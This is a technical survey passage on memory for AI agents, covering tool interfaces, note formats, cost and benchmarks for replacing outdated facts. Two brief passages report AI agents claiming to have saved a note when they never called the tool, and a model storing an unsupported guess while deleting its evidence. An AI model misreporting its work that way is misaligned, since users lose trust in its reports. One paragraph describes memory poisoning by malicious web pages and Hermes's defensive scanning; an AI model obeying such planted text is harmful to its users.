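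Some systems use a separate model, called a memory manager, to read the conversation and update the notes so that the main agent doesn't have to. If the manager runs after every turn and reads 3,000 tokens of notes and the newest 2,000 tokens of conversation, its input totals 500,000 tokens over the session. On Fable 5.2, that costs as much as all of the main agent's input with caching. Running the manager every ten turns cuts the total to 230,000 tokens. A cheaper model also helps, but not always as much as its price suggests. Reading the finished 200,000-token history once with GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million tokens, would cost 40 cents. Fable 5.2 could read it from the cache for 4 cents if the main agent got one more request, to update the notes, before the cache expired.

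### Waiting time

A long prompt takes longer to process, which delays the start of every reply. Caching can cut the time to the first token by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. Notes keep prompts short but add calls, and the user has to wait for each one. In the second session of He's experiment, the agent spent its first two calls looking through its memory directory before it opened a document. The run with all three methods needed 13 calls, compared with five for the plain run.

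A developer can hide some of this delay by loading the notes into the prompt at the start and updating them in the background after the agent replies. However, a user who moves a budget meeting to Thursday and opens a new chat a few seconds later may still get an answer based on the old note, because the update hasn't finished.

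## Designing the memory tools and the form of a note

To correct a note, an agent has to find it, indicate which note it means, change it and learn whether the change succeeded. How often each step fails depends partly on the tools the developer provides, which differ considerably across four published interfaces. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model a folder of files. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, keeps two short lists of entries, as described in the company's *Persistent Memory* documentation. The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) operates desktop programs and websites by mouse and keyboard and has a single tool for making notes during a task. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a tool that summarises parts of the model's history and deletes the originals.

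| Interface | Commands | How the model points at old text | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's memory tool | view, create, str_replace, insert, delete, rename | Quotes a passage that occurs exactly once in the file | Up to the developer |
| Hermes | add, patch, remove | Quotes a piece of text that occurs in only one entry | 2,200 characters for the agent's notes, 1,375 for the user's profile |
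| NorthCUA | note | It doesn't; it writes a new note | 8,000 characters per note |
| Memory as Action | prune_context | Lists the identifiers of past tool calls | None on the summary itself |

### Files or a list of entries

When memory is a folder of files, the agent decides how to organize it. In Anthropic's memory tool, `view` returns either a listing of the folder, with names and sizes, or the text of one file with line numbers. `create` makes a new file and fails if the name already exists. `str_replace` swaps one passage for another, `insert` adds text at a given line, `rename` moves a file, and `delete` removes a file or a folder and its contents. No command deletes a single line, so the agent has to use `str_replace` to replace it with an empty string.

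The model sees only a file's name until it opens the file, so a bad name can keep it from finding a note. If Claude leaves the folder cluttered, developers can add an instruction supplied by Anthropic to keep the contents organised and avoid creating new files.

Hermes keeps a plain list instead. One file, MEMORY.md, holds the agent's notes on its environment and work, and another, USER.md, holds a profile of the user. At the start of a session, the program copies both files whole into the prompt, under a header that shows the percentage of space used, so the agent sees them without having to call a read command. Edits go to disk at once but reach the prompt only in the next session. On a messaging service such as Telegram, one chat can run for weeks as a single session, so the notes in the prompt may be weeks old. Nous Research advises users to start a new session at natural breaks, such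 as the end of a task.

A list like this works only while it is short. A larger store can be a database, as in *Uni-Mem* (2026), where a separate model manages the notes. Each note is a record with its own identifier, and this model searches for records by meaning before it edits them.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) combines two approaches by giving its agent two files with opposite rules. The agent may only add entries to the end of its event log and must never rewrite or delete old ones. In its file of lessons, it must rewrite a disproven line in place instead of adding a new line marked "revised". The prompt includes the lessons in full but the log only as one-line summaries. This division is sensible because a record of what happened on 3 March never becomes false, while a lesson may.

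### Identifiers or matching text

When a tool finds a note by its identifier, the wording of the old note doesn't matter. *Uni-Mem*'s manager calls `update_memory` with a record's identifier and the new text, and the record keeps its identifier after the update. But an identifier doesn't show what the note says, so if the model copies another note's identifier by mistake, the program overwrites that unrelated note and reports success.

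With text matching, a mistake usually produces an error. If the agent misquotes the note, nothing matches, and Hermes returns the entries that look most similar. If the quoted text occurs more than once, the reply that Anthropic recommends lists the lines where it occurs, while Hermes returns a request for a more specific quotation.

Matching can still silently change the wrong note if the quotation is too short. Suppose an agent wants to move the budget meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, but the store no longer mentions that meeting and does contain "Dentist: Tuesday 14:00". If the agent replaces "Tuesday" with "Thursday", it changes the day of the dentist appointment in the store instead.

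### Replacing a note in one step or two

Hermes used to have a `replace` command, which overwrote the whole entry that matched the quoted text. Models used it like an ordinary find-and-replace. If an entry listed a user's operating system, shell and editor, a model might use it to replace "VS Code" with "Zed" and reduce the whole entry to "Zed". Nous Research therefore removed the command and introduced `patch`, which changes only the quoted words. A model that still calls `replace` gets an error that points it to `patch`.

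An agent can also remove the old note and add a new one. If it does this in two separate calls, an interruption after the removal loses the fact, while adding first leaves both versions in the store if the removal then fails. Hermes lets the agent send several operations as one batch.

The other approach is never to overwrite anything. In *Verifiable Memory* (2026), updating a note creates a revised version and keeps the previous one. Deleting a note requires a reason and only hides it from ordinary searches. The tool for adding notes rejects any that lack a source or duplicate an active note. Keeping old versions and deleted notes uses some disk space but makes every mistake reversible, which seems worthwhile for any store that isn't tiny.

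NorthCUA's agent can't edit its notes. Its `note` tool takes a text, an optional reason of up to 2,000 characters, and a kind (fact, mistake, precaution, plan, constraint, decision or other). For example, the agent might note an overdue total from a spreadsheet before switching to the report where the figure belongs. When the figure changes, the agent writes a replacement note, and the program can then stop showing the old one. None of the three arguments refers to an earlier note, so the program presumably has to work out which note the new one replaces. The next section covers this problem, called same-fact detection.

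### Size limits

Hermes's 2,200-character limit allows about 800 tokens, or 8 to 15 typical entries. When an addition would exceed the limit, the tool rejects it and returns all the current entries, along with the number of characters to free. In Nous Research's example, the store holds 2,100 characters, the new entry has 250, and the agent has to free 153, presumably because the separator between entries takes up three. The agent then sends one batch that shortens or removes old entries and adds the new one, and the tool applies the limit only to the final result.

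A limit like this makes the agent reread its notes when it has a reason to discard some, but the agent may not discard the outdated ones. In Spencer's test, a size-limited set of curated notes had lost much of its early material after nine weeks.

Limits also lead agents to write crowded entries. Nous Research recommends putting several related facts in one entry, such as a user's operating system, shell and editor. *Uni-Mem* instead instructs its manager to put each new fact in a separate record. Both rules suit their settings. Packing saves space when every note sits in every prompt, and `patch` makes it fairly safe. In a searchable database, space is plentiful, and a record with one fact is easier to find and replace.

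Anthropic sets no limit of its own. It advises developers to watch file sizes, cap the number of characters returned per read, and consider clearing out files that haven't been read for a long time.

### Who writes, and when

In all four interfaces, the acting agent writes notes during the task, while the details are still in its context. But it can forget to write, or claim to have saved a note when it hasn't. According to Nous Research, the most common complaint about Hermes's memory is that the agent answers "Done, I'll remember that" but the information is missing from the next session. In the large majority of these cases, the model never called the tool. Models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters often do this, and Nous Research recommends using a stronger model instead of adding instructions. Users can open the memory file to check whether a note was saved.

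Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with larger models. Their tool, `prune_context`, takes a summary and a list of past tool calls for the program to delete from the history. The summary stays in the prompt, so the method is closer to compaction than to storing a note, except that the agent chooses when to prune and which calls to delete. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both strong models in 2025, used the tool unreliably without training to use it. They ignored it, called it repeatedly or lost track of the task after an edit.

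Training helped. On research tasks with two to eight questions at once, a trained 14-billion-parameter model with the tool answered 59% of the questions and used 82,000 tokens per task. The same base model, trained the same way without the tool, answered 51% and used 193,000 tokens. A version that had to prune its history every five turns scored 58%, so letting the model choose when to prune added very little.

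The tool also lets a model store a guess and permanently delete the search results behind it. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model had searched without success for an actress born in 1956 who had recorded a certain song. It then wrote a summary concluding that the answer must be a particular singer, though no evidence linked that singer to the song. It deleted seven search results in the same call and answered wrongly.

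Some systems also look for things to save after a turn ends. Hermes, for example, can do this by rerunning the conversation through a model. By default it uses the main model, because the conversation is already in that model's cache. Nous Research found that a cheaper model working from a digest of the conversation cost three to five times less and saved the same notes. The review can add notes without approval, but the user must approve its edits and removals, even if they have not asked to approve changes. This protects good notes from an unsupervised process, but an outdated note that the review has found stays in the prompt until the user approves its edit or removal.

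A separate manager such as *Uni-Mem*'s doesn't depend on the acting agent to save notes, but it has only the information the program passes to it. Having two full agents share one store is worse. Nous Research warns against it for Hermes because each agent would build on the other's entries until the notes contained things that neither agent nor the user had written.

Text in the store ends up in later prompts, whoever wrote it. A malicious web page that gets a sentence into the store could therefore influence the agent for months. Hermes scans each entry for patterns typical of such attacks and blocks any entry that matches.

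### What a good note contains

A note has to make sense to a reader who has seen nothing else. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* has instructions to imagine its future self reading the file and to ask whether each entry would be clear. For a fact that may change, five things matter most.

| Part | In the meeting note | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Only the date of the budget meeting | An edit to one fact damages another |
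| Absolute date | Tue 3 March 2026 | "Tuesday" means a different day each week |
| Source | Dana, chat, 27 Feb 2026 | Nobody can check the note, or tell which of two notes is newer |
| Scope | Finance team | The agent applies it to another team's budget meeting |
| End condition | Until the meeting happens or moves | The note still looks current in April |

A date in a note should be no more precise than the evidence. If a user says only that she changed jobs "in May", the agent should record the month without adding a day.

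None of the four interfaces has a separate field for the date, the source, the scope or the end condition. NorthCUA's reason and kind fields come closest, and the other three interfaces take free text. A developer who wants these parts has to describe the format in the prompt or add arguments to the tool. Adding arguments is safer because the program can refuse a call that leaves one empty, as the tool in *Verifiable Memory* does when a note has no source.

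The extra parts take up room. The full meeting note in the example below has 130 characters. Hermes's store could hold about 16 notes of that length, or more than 80 as short as "Budget meeting: Tuesday". A fact that never changes, such as the user's native language, hardly needs an end condition.

### The budget meeting in five tool calls

The example uses Anthropic's commands. On Friday 27 February 2026 a user called Dana tells the agent that the finance team's budget meeting is on Tuesday at ten. On Tuesday morning, in a new session, Dana writes, "Let's move the budget meeting to Thursday."

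1. On the Friday, the agent calls `create` with the path `/memories/meetings.md` and the text `Budget meeting (finance team): Tue 3 March 2026, 10:00. Source: Dana, chat, 27 Feb 2026. Holds until the meeting happens or moves.` The program confirms that it has created the file.
2. On the Tuesday, the agent calls `view` on `/memories`. The listing shows `meetings.md` and its size but none of its text.
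3. The agent guesses at the wording. It calls `str_replace` to change `Budget meeting: Tuesday` to `Budget meeting: Thursday`. The program replies: "No replacement was performed, old_str `Budget meeting: Tuesday` did not appear verbatim in /memories/meetings.md."
4. The agent calls `view` on the file itself and gets the line as it stands.
5. The agent calls `str_replace` again. This time it quotes the whole line and replaces it with `Budget meeting (finance team): Thu 5 March 2026, time unconfirmed (was Tue 3 March, 10:00). Source: Dana, chat, 3 March 2026. Holds until the meeting happens or moves.` The program confirms the edit and shows the new line.

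The error message in the third step makes recovery possible because the agent can tell from it that the file exists and only the wording was wrong. The obvious next move is to read the file. If the reply were only "failed", the agent might give up on the edit and `insert` a second line, leaving both days in the store. Hermes's error would have included the closest entries, making the fourth call unnecessary. The agent could also have avoided the third call by reading the file before the first edit.

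The agent has to replace the whole line in the last step. If it changed only the date, the note would cite the message of 27 February as the source for Thursday, although that message gave the day as Tuesday. It also shouldn't copy the ten o'clock start without noting that Dana never confirmed that time for Thursday.

### Deciding what to store

An agent writes notes before it knows what anyone will ask, so Nous Research gives its Hermes agent lists of what to save and what to skip. Hermes saves the user's preferences, facts about the computer it runs on, corrections, project conventions and completed work. It skips vague remarks, raw data, temporary file paths and anything a web search would turn up again. These rules seem sound, but following them is harder. Nous Research says Hermes saves such things without being asked, yet its troubleshooting advice lists facts "mentioned in passing"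 among the things Hermes won't remember.

Leaving out what the agent can look up again also helps when facts change. If the budget meeting is in a shared calendar, a note with the calendar's location stays correct when the meeting moves, but a copied date becomes wrong. The agent should copy such a fact only if it won't be able to reach the source when it needs the answer.

In one experiment, storing everything did worse than storing nothing new. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that keep records of past tasks and look up the most similar ones as examples for each new task. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network from traffic data. Each ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, started with 100 to 180 example records, and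 worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right under four rules for adding records.

| What the agent added to its store | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose result matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

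Storing everything clearly hurt two of the agents. It made no real difference on network attacks, where the gap of a quarter of a point amounts to three cases in 1,200. Strict selection worked best for all three agents. Selection by a language model nearly doubled the score on medical records but left the driving agent worse off than with no additions.

The cause is that agents copy their stored examples. When a stored task closely resembled the new one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output, whether or not it was correct. If the agent stored a wrong output, it had two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. To measure this effect on the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or when a language model selected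 what to store. The gap closed under strict selection.

The strict rule is unrealistic because it compares each result with the correct answer, which a working agent doesn't have. It stands in for a person who checks every result. The records are also worked examples, not facts about a user, so the percentages are weak evidence about a personal assistant's note store. The copying probably carries over, since an agent that finds "Budget meeting: Tuesday" in its notes has no reason to doubt it. Current models probably judge their own results better than GPT-4o-mini does, which would bring the realistic rule closer to the strict one.

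### SoMem: notes that keep their evidence

When the writer can't know which details will matter, it helps to keep the original documents as well as the notes. *Librarian Agents* (2026) trains models to build folders of summary files for questions that nobody has asked yet. Each summary links to its source documents, and the delete command removes only summaries.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to conversations. Its system, SoMem, saves every message as an unchangeable source record. The agent then writes notes in ordinary text documents, one per topic, and decides how to group them, when to split a document and when to rewrite a paragraph. Each statement has a footnote with the event's date and links to the supporting messages. When a meeting changes venue, for example, the agent revises the existing paragraph, which then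 cites both the original plan and the notice of the move.

The program around the agent, which the paper calls the runtime, accepts an edit only after checking that the source records are unchanged, every link points to something that exists, and the dates are valid. If an edit fails a check, the store stays as it was. After each accepted edit, the program rebuilds a timeline, an index of links between paragraphs and a list of the newest paragraphs, so the agent never has to keep several versions of a fact consistent. The program can't check whether a note is true or whether the agent left something out.

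To answer a question, the agent starts with a short file of lasting preferences and background, the list of newest paragraphs and an inventory of files. It can then search and read freely, and follow a footnote back to the original message. Fu and colleagues tested SoMem on three public sets of questions about long conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both writing the notes and answering from them. SoMem had the best overall score on all three. On LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions about ten conversations, it reached 89.0%, compared with 86.3% for the best rival memory system and 84.2% for putting the full history in the prompt.

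Most of that score comes from the original messages. When Fu and colleagues blocked access to the source records on LoCoMo, accuracy fell to 80.3%. When they let the agent search only the messages, accuracy was still 86.0%, and the final prompt was a quarter as long. The notes therefore added about three points over searching the messages alone. The agent didn't rebuild its notes for these tests, so the results show only what the finished store contributes when the agent reads it.

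SoMem is expensive. The whole LoCoMo run cost about $230, or would have cost about $96 with discounts for cached text. Two simpler systems, Mem0 and LightMem, cost less than $7 each and scored 80% and 78%. Roughly half of the $230 went on building SoMem's notes, which only has to be done once. Other models can then reuse the notes. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% when any of three models wrote the notes and any of four answered from them.

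SoMem's weak point is questions about changed facts, which matter most for keeping notes current. On these questions in LongMemEval, the benchmark that Patel also used, SoMem with GPT-6 Luna scored 78%, against 92% for the full history and about 91% for both Mem0 and LightMem. On another benchmark, BEAM, SoMem scored 49 out of 100 for updated facts, against 59 for Mem0. One possible reason is that a search through the unchangeable messages returns the old value as readily as the new one. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the notes and answered the questions, the LongMemEval score rose to 91%, so the design doesn't rule out good results on changed facts. Fu and colleagues changed the model for both tasks at once, so it's unclear whether GPT-6 Luna failed to update the notes or failed to pick the current value when it read them.

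## Replacing a note when a newer version of the fact arrives

When a new statement arrives, a memory system first has to work out whether it updates a stored note. Most systems search the store, then have a language model decide.

### Extract, search, decide

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that a memory manager runs after each exchange between the user and the agent. Several other systems use roughly the same procedure.

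1. A language model reads the two newest messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and writes out the facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the program fetches the ten most similar notes. It measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The model sees the new fact next to those ten notes and picks one of four operations. ADD creates a note, UPDATE enriches an existing one, DELETE removes a note that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.
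4. The program carries out the operation.

Followed literally, Mem0's published algorithm would lose the day of the budget meeting. When "Thursday" contradicts the stored "Tuesday", DELETE removes the old note without storing the new fact. UPDATE would not apply, because it replaces a note only if the new text contains more information. The released software handled a similar change correctly. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) gave Mem0 release 0.1.118 the statement "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and then "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Mem0 added a note for the first and updated it for the second, leaving one note with the right team.

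ERASE, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed for news articles and conversations in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, starts from the old notes instead. When a document arrives, the program fetches the stored facts most similar to it, and a model judges whether the document supports each fact, makes it false, or doesn't affect it. If the store contains "Mary works in a warehouse", a message that Mary spent the day loading packages supports the fact, a message about her jog doesn't affect it, and a message that she got fired makes it false. The program marks false facts with a date, asks the model whether it can rewrite them into something true, and then adds the document's own facts. Compared with a store that only adds facts, ERASE raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points with the open model Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 points with Llama-3-8B, also an open model. It made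 little difference when a change was only implied.

In both procedures, the model considers only the notes that the search returns, so it cannot correct an old note that the search misses.

### Recognising the same fact

Two statements about the same fact are easy to match when they use the same name. Matching is harder when, for example, a stored note records that Marcelo Ebrard, a Mexican politician, holds one office, and a later message begins "Ebrard now occupies the office of". A program that searches for the full name finds no match, and one that compares embeddings can't rely on a shared full name, which would have been the strongest similarity between the two sentences.

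Murshed built StaleBench to measure the effect of such misses. From Wikidata, a public database, Murshed selected 892 facts, such as athletes' teams, politicians' offices and companies' owners, that had a single value in each year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once. Murshed used 424 of them to tune the methods and tested on the other 468. A program turned every value into a sentence, about half of them in varied wording, and added the 995 test sentences to the store in chronological order. It then asked one question per fact, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?"

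When the store kept every note and returned the most similar one first, that note was outdated for 53.0% of the questions and current for 46.4%. For example, one question names Sagan but neither of the teams in the two notes about him, so both notes match it about equally well. The facts had 2.1 values on average, so picking one at random would do about as well.

One remedy that takes little computation is to retrieve the few most similar notes and put the newest first, which raised the score to 92.5%. But the outdated notes remain, and for 97% of the questions, the first five notes contained both a current and an outdated value. This can mislead the answering model if the notes have no dates. The remedy also works worst for the facts that change most, putting the current value first only 53% of the time on the 45 facts with three or more values.

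Replacing the old note avoids this, provided the store recognises that note. Murshed compared several ways of replacing notes, first with full names throughout and then with a short form in every later statement whose subject had one. The table shows how often the first note returned was the current one.

| How the store recognises a new version | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't (keeps everything) | 46.4% | 11.1% |
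| It doesn't, but puts the newest of the most similar notes first | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Embeddings more similar than a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| A language model's judgment (GLM-4.6) | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Fuzzy name, in notes | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Table of short names, in notes | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Fuzzy name, in notes and questions | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Table of short names, in notes and questions | 99.4% | 91.2% |
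| Perfect recognition, in notes | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching looks nearly perfect in the first column only because every sentence repeats the full name. When sentences used short names, it scattered 89% of the facts over several notes. Fuzzy matching links a name to the most similar entry in a list of known names, if the two are similar enough. It measures similarity by comparing three-letter pieces of the names. "Ebrard" has four pieces (Ebr, bra, rar, ard), all of which are among the twelve in "Marcelo Ebrard", so the two names share 4 of 12.

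Even perfect recognition of new statements reached only 82.7% with short names. It left one note per fact, but that note might say "Ebrard" while the question said "Marcelo Ebrard", and for 17% of the questions the similarity search returned a note about somebody else. Matching names in the question too solves most of this. The program identifies the question's subject and looks up that subject's notes directly, with no extra model calls.

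Fuzzy matching needs a list of names, and the list in this test contained exactly the subjects of the questions. When Murshed extended it to 2,995 names, the score for fuzzy matching of both notes and questions dropped to about 63% with short names. Fuzzy matching also can't link "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, because the two have no two consecutive letters in common. Murshed tested 1,176 short forms that people use, taken from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and kept the shortened names for subjects that had none. Fuzzy matching of notes and questions then scored 67.9%, and a complete table of short names scored 95.9%. A developer whose agent deals with a limited set of people and projects could keep such a table, adding "the money thing" to the entry for the budget meeting the first time someone uses it.

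GLM-4.6, an open model from 2025, did worse than plain name matching. For each new statement, Murshed gave the model the four most similar stored statements and asked which, if any, were about the same fact. The correct match was among the four 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short names, but the model often did not link it to the new statement. It rarely linked statements about different facts. With short names, it created 10 notes that mixed different facts, while the similarity threshold created 98. Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, and gave the model no list of names, so a current model with such a list would probably do much better.

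StaleBench also makes the task easier than it is for a personal assistant. Its 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects, so recognising the name nearly always identifies the fact. Most of an assistant's notes are about its user, so the name doesn't identify the fact, and the system has to tell the user's home address from a work address, or one Tuesday meeting from another. The test sentences come from templates and the questions always give the full name, so the test includes no pronouns and no surrounding conversation. A manager that reads the last ten messages, as Mem0's does, can sometimes restore a full name before it stores the fact, though.

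Some facts can have several values at once, so a new value shouldn't replace the old one. A politician may hold two offices, and a user who says "I also work at the library" hasn't left the first job. Murshed ran a larger test with 2,904 facts, most of them of this kind. A store that kept one note per fact, even with perfect recognition, returned 89% of the currently valid values in its first five notes, while a store that kept everything and favoured recent notes returned 94%.

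### Overwriting or invalidating

Once the system has matched a new statement to an old note, it can overwrite the note or invalidate it, which means keeping it but marking it as no longer current. The choice matters most when the match is wrong, because overwriting loses the old note.

With full names, the store overwrote a note 482 times using the similarity threshold. In 73 of those cases the overwritten note was about a different fact, and 26 facts ended up with no note, so no later search can recover them. If the store had invalidated the notes instead, a person or a later review could have restored them.

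Invalidating old notes was as accurate as overwriting them when the matching was good. With the table of short names applied to the notes, both scored 97.2% with full names and 77.6% with short ones. The only drawback of invalidating was a larger store, with 995 notes instead of 467. With the similarity threshold, invalidating did slightly worse than overwriting, 82.1% against 85.9% with full names, because a wrongly invalidated note ranks below the unrelated one that replaced it.

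Invalidation also lets a system record when a fact was true. The memory software company Zep builds its service on Graphiti, an open-source engine that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe two timelines in *Zep*, one for when a fact held in the world and one for when the system recorded it. Each fact therefore has four dates, a start and an end on each timeline.

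Suppose Dana's team had already agreed on Monday to move the budget meeting to Thursday, a day before Dana mentioned it to the agent.

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget meeting is on Tue 3 March | 27 Feb | 2 March | 27 Feb | 3 March |
| Budget meeting is on Thu 5 March | 2 March | | 3 March | |

If, on Monday evening, the agent booked a room for Tuesday, the first two dates show that the plan had already changed by then, and the last two show that the agent had no way of knowing. A store that keeps only one date per note can't show whether the agent overlooked the change or hadn't been told about it.

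Graphiti fills in these dates as messages arrive. A model extracts the people and things in a message. Embedding and keyword searches then find stored entries that may match them, and a model decides whether they do. Next, a model extracts the facts and works out dates from phrases such as "two weeks ago", relative to the time of the message. Finally, a model compares each new fact with similar old ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, the program sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. Zep's documentation page *Facts* warns that these dates are inferred and don't prove that the fact is true.

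The dates are especially useful when news arrives late. An agent might import an old email about the Tuesday meeting after it has already recorded Thursday. A program that always keeps the latest arrival would then put Tuesday back. Murshed simulated this by having the last two versions of some facts arrive in the wrong order. Overwriting with exact name matching scored 97.2% when every statement arrived in order, 87.5% when a tenth of the facts were affected, and 48.6% when half were. The store looked consistent throughout because it held one note per fact, even though many of the notes were wrong. A version that overwrote only if the new statement had a later date stayed at 97.2%. That version fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates instead, so a developer has to know whether to trust the dates or the order of arrival.

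Zep's engineering post *Beyond Static Graphs* gives an example of sorting facts by date. In September 2024, a user called Josh writes that he divorced Jane the previous month, and then that he married her in August 2005. Although the marriage arrives second, Graphiti compares the two dates and marks the marriage as the fact that ended. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a simpler rule, under which Graphiti gives priority to newer information. Murshed's test of Graphiti used only facts that arrived in chronological order, so it doesn't show which rule the current software follows.

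### What real systems do with an update

Murshed also ran two releases of Mem0, along with Graphiti, LangMem (a memory library from the software company LangChain) and a reconstruction of ERASE, on 150 of the test facts. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, managed the notes in every system, and Murshed repeated some of the runs with GLM-4.6. Qwen2.5-14B then answered each question from the first five notes the store returned, shown without dates.

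| System | Model managing the notes | Current value first, full names | Current value first, short names | Correct answers, full names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 | Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 21% | 72% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 15% | 63% |
| Graphiti, default search | Qwen2.5-14B | 35% | 18% | 59% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 64% | 89% |
| LangMem | Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 41% | 83% |
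| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | 15% | 16% | 61% |
| ERASE | Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 71% | 87% |
| ERASE | GLM-4.6 | 95% | 71% | 98% |
| Everything kept, most similar first | none | 46% | 14% | 57% |
| Fuzzy name, in notes and questions | none | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The last row makes fuzzy matching look better than it is, for the reasons given above, and with only 150 facts, differences of a few points mean little. The statements also describe public figures in the third person, while these products mostly record what users say about themselves. The facts in the test change at most once a year, and it includes no retractions such as "sorry, I misread the calendar, it was never Tuesday". The test does show where each system loses track of an update, and the cause differs from system to system.

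Mem0 release 2.0.11 no longer decides whether to update existing notes when a fact arrives, as an older release did. It kept both the outdated and the newer statement about Peter Sagan and returned the outdated one first. In the test, it only added notes, and it made 857 from 329 statements because it also splits a statement into several notes. The older release made 149 updates and 31 deletions and ended with 238 notes.

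Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains why the company dropped the second model call, which compared new facts with old notes. The call was slow, and it lost information. Overwriting sometimes erased key details, and deleting sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Mem0 gives the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. An agent that knows only the new city can't tell what the user means by "my old neighborhood". Extraction now uses one call that only adds notes, and it takes about half as long.

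These are good reasons to keep the old fact but weaker reasons to leave it unmarked, since invalidation also keeps both facts and records which one is current. Mem0 relies on search to find the current fact. According to its migration guide, after a change "the most relevant, current information surfaces first". In Murshed's test, the current fact came first for 48% of the questions, about as often as with plain similarity search. In May 2026 the company added ranking by time for phrases such as "right now", according to the release notes on Mem0's *Platform* (2026). That feature is part of the hosted service, while Murshed tested the open-source library.

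Mem0 reports that its score on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts rose from 79.5% to 93.6% with the new design, close to the roughly 91% that Fu and colleagues measured. The same release also added keyword search, name matching, and notes on the agent's own statements, so the gain can't be attributed to no longer updating notes. The scores also come from the hosted service. On contradictions in BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens or more, the new design scored only 36% at one million tokens and 33% at ten million.

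The older release wasn't clearly better in Murshed's test. It answered 72% of questions correctly with full names, against 63% for the newer release, but only 50% with short names, against 58%. When Qwen2.5-14B managed the notes, an update often changed a note's label but not its text. For 84 of the 150 questions, the search returned a note that Mem0 had marked as updated but that still gave the old value. To measure how often updates replaced the old value, Murshed kept only the oldest note on each subject and asked the questions again. A store that never replaces anything should then give almost only outdated answers, and the newer release was right 1% of the time. The older one was right 35% of the time, so it had replaced the old value for roughly a third of the facts.

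Keeping every note can work if the program selects the right ones when it reads the store. When Murshed applied fuzzy name matching to the question and passed on only the newest note about each subject, correct answers rose to 90% for the older release and 99% for the newer one. In this test the newest statement is always the current one, which won't be true of a real archive with late or mistaken reports.

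Other systems from 2026 also differ in how they handle outdated facts. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM only adds notes and sorts out changes when a question arrives, MemStrata retires old facts by fixed rules, and TOKI keeps overridden facts in an audit record.

Graphiti recognised updates well, invalidating 157 facts in a test that contained 179 changes. But its default search returns invalidated facts along with valid ones, and for 96 of the 150 questions it ranked an invalidated fact above a valid one. The top-ranked fact was current for 35% of the questions, which is worse than similarity search without any memory system. When Murshed sorted the same results so that valid facts came first, the figure rose to 83%. Switching to GLM-4.6 barely changed either number, because the fault lies in the search rather than the model.

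*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) had already pointed out in January that Zep ignores time when it searches. Zep does offer date filters, but a developer has to switch them on (Zep, *Searching the Graph*). The hosted service also includes each fact's date range in the text it prepares for the model, which should let a capable model discard outdated facts.

Graphiti scored even lower in a second test. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran it on 385 difficult cases with the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and it passed 13% of those in which an update used different wording. This is partly because Graphiti rewords the facts it returns, while the test looked for the original words. Stores that keep the raw text scored between 82% and 100% in most categories, so Graphiti's low score reflects lost wording more than missed updates.

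LangMem shows a model the new statement next to similar notes and lets it add and revise notes in a single call. Deletion is off by default. With Qwen2.5-14B, LangMem made 375 revisions and 327 additions, and the current value came first for 77% of the questions. It also stored information that was not in any statement, such as a guess that the user was interested in cycling.

GLM-4.6 used the same library to write biographies. One note read "Career: Honda (2000–2003), Yamaha (2004–2010)" and continued up to 2021. For 72% of the questions, the first note named both the current value and an older one. A quarter of the first notes mentioned years after 2020, when the test data end, so the model had added facts from its training, some of them true. Correct answers fell from 83% to 61%, partly because the test counts a later value as wrong. A dated history like this may still help with questions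 about the past, but for questions about the present, a note should state the current value separately.

ERASE did best of the four when GLM-4.6 made the decisions. It put the current value first for 95% of the questions, and 98% of the answers were correct. ERASE is not available as a product, so Murshed rebuilt it from the paper. For each new statement, the model received the five most similar stored facts and kept, rewrote or deleted each one.

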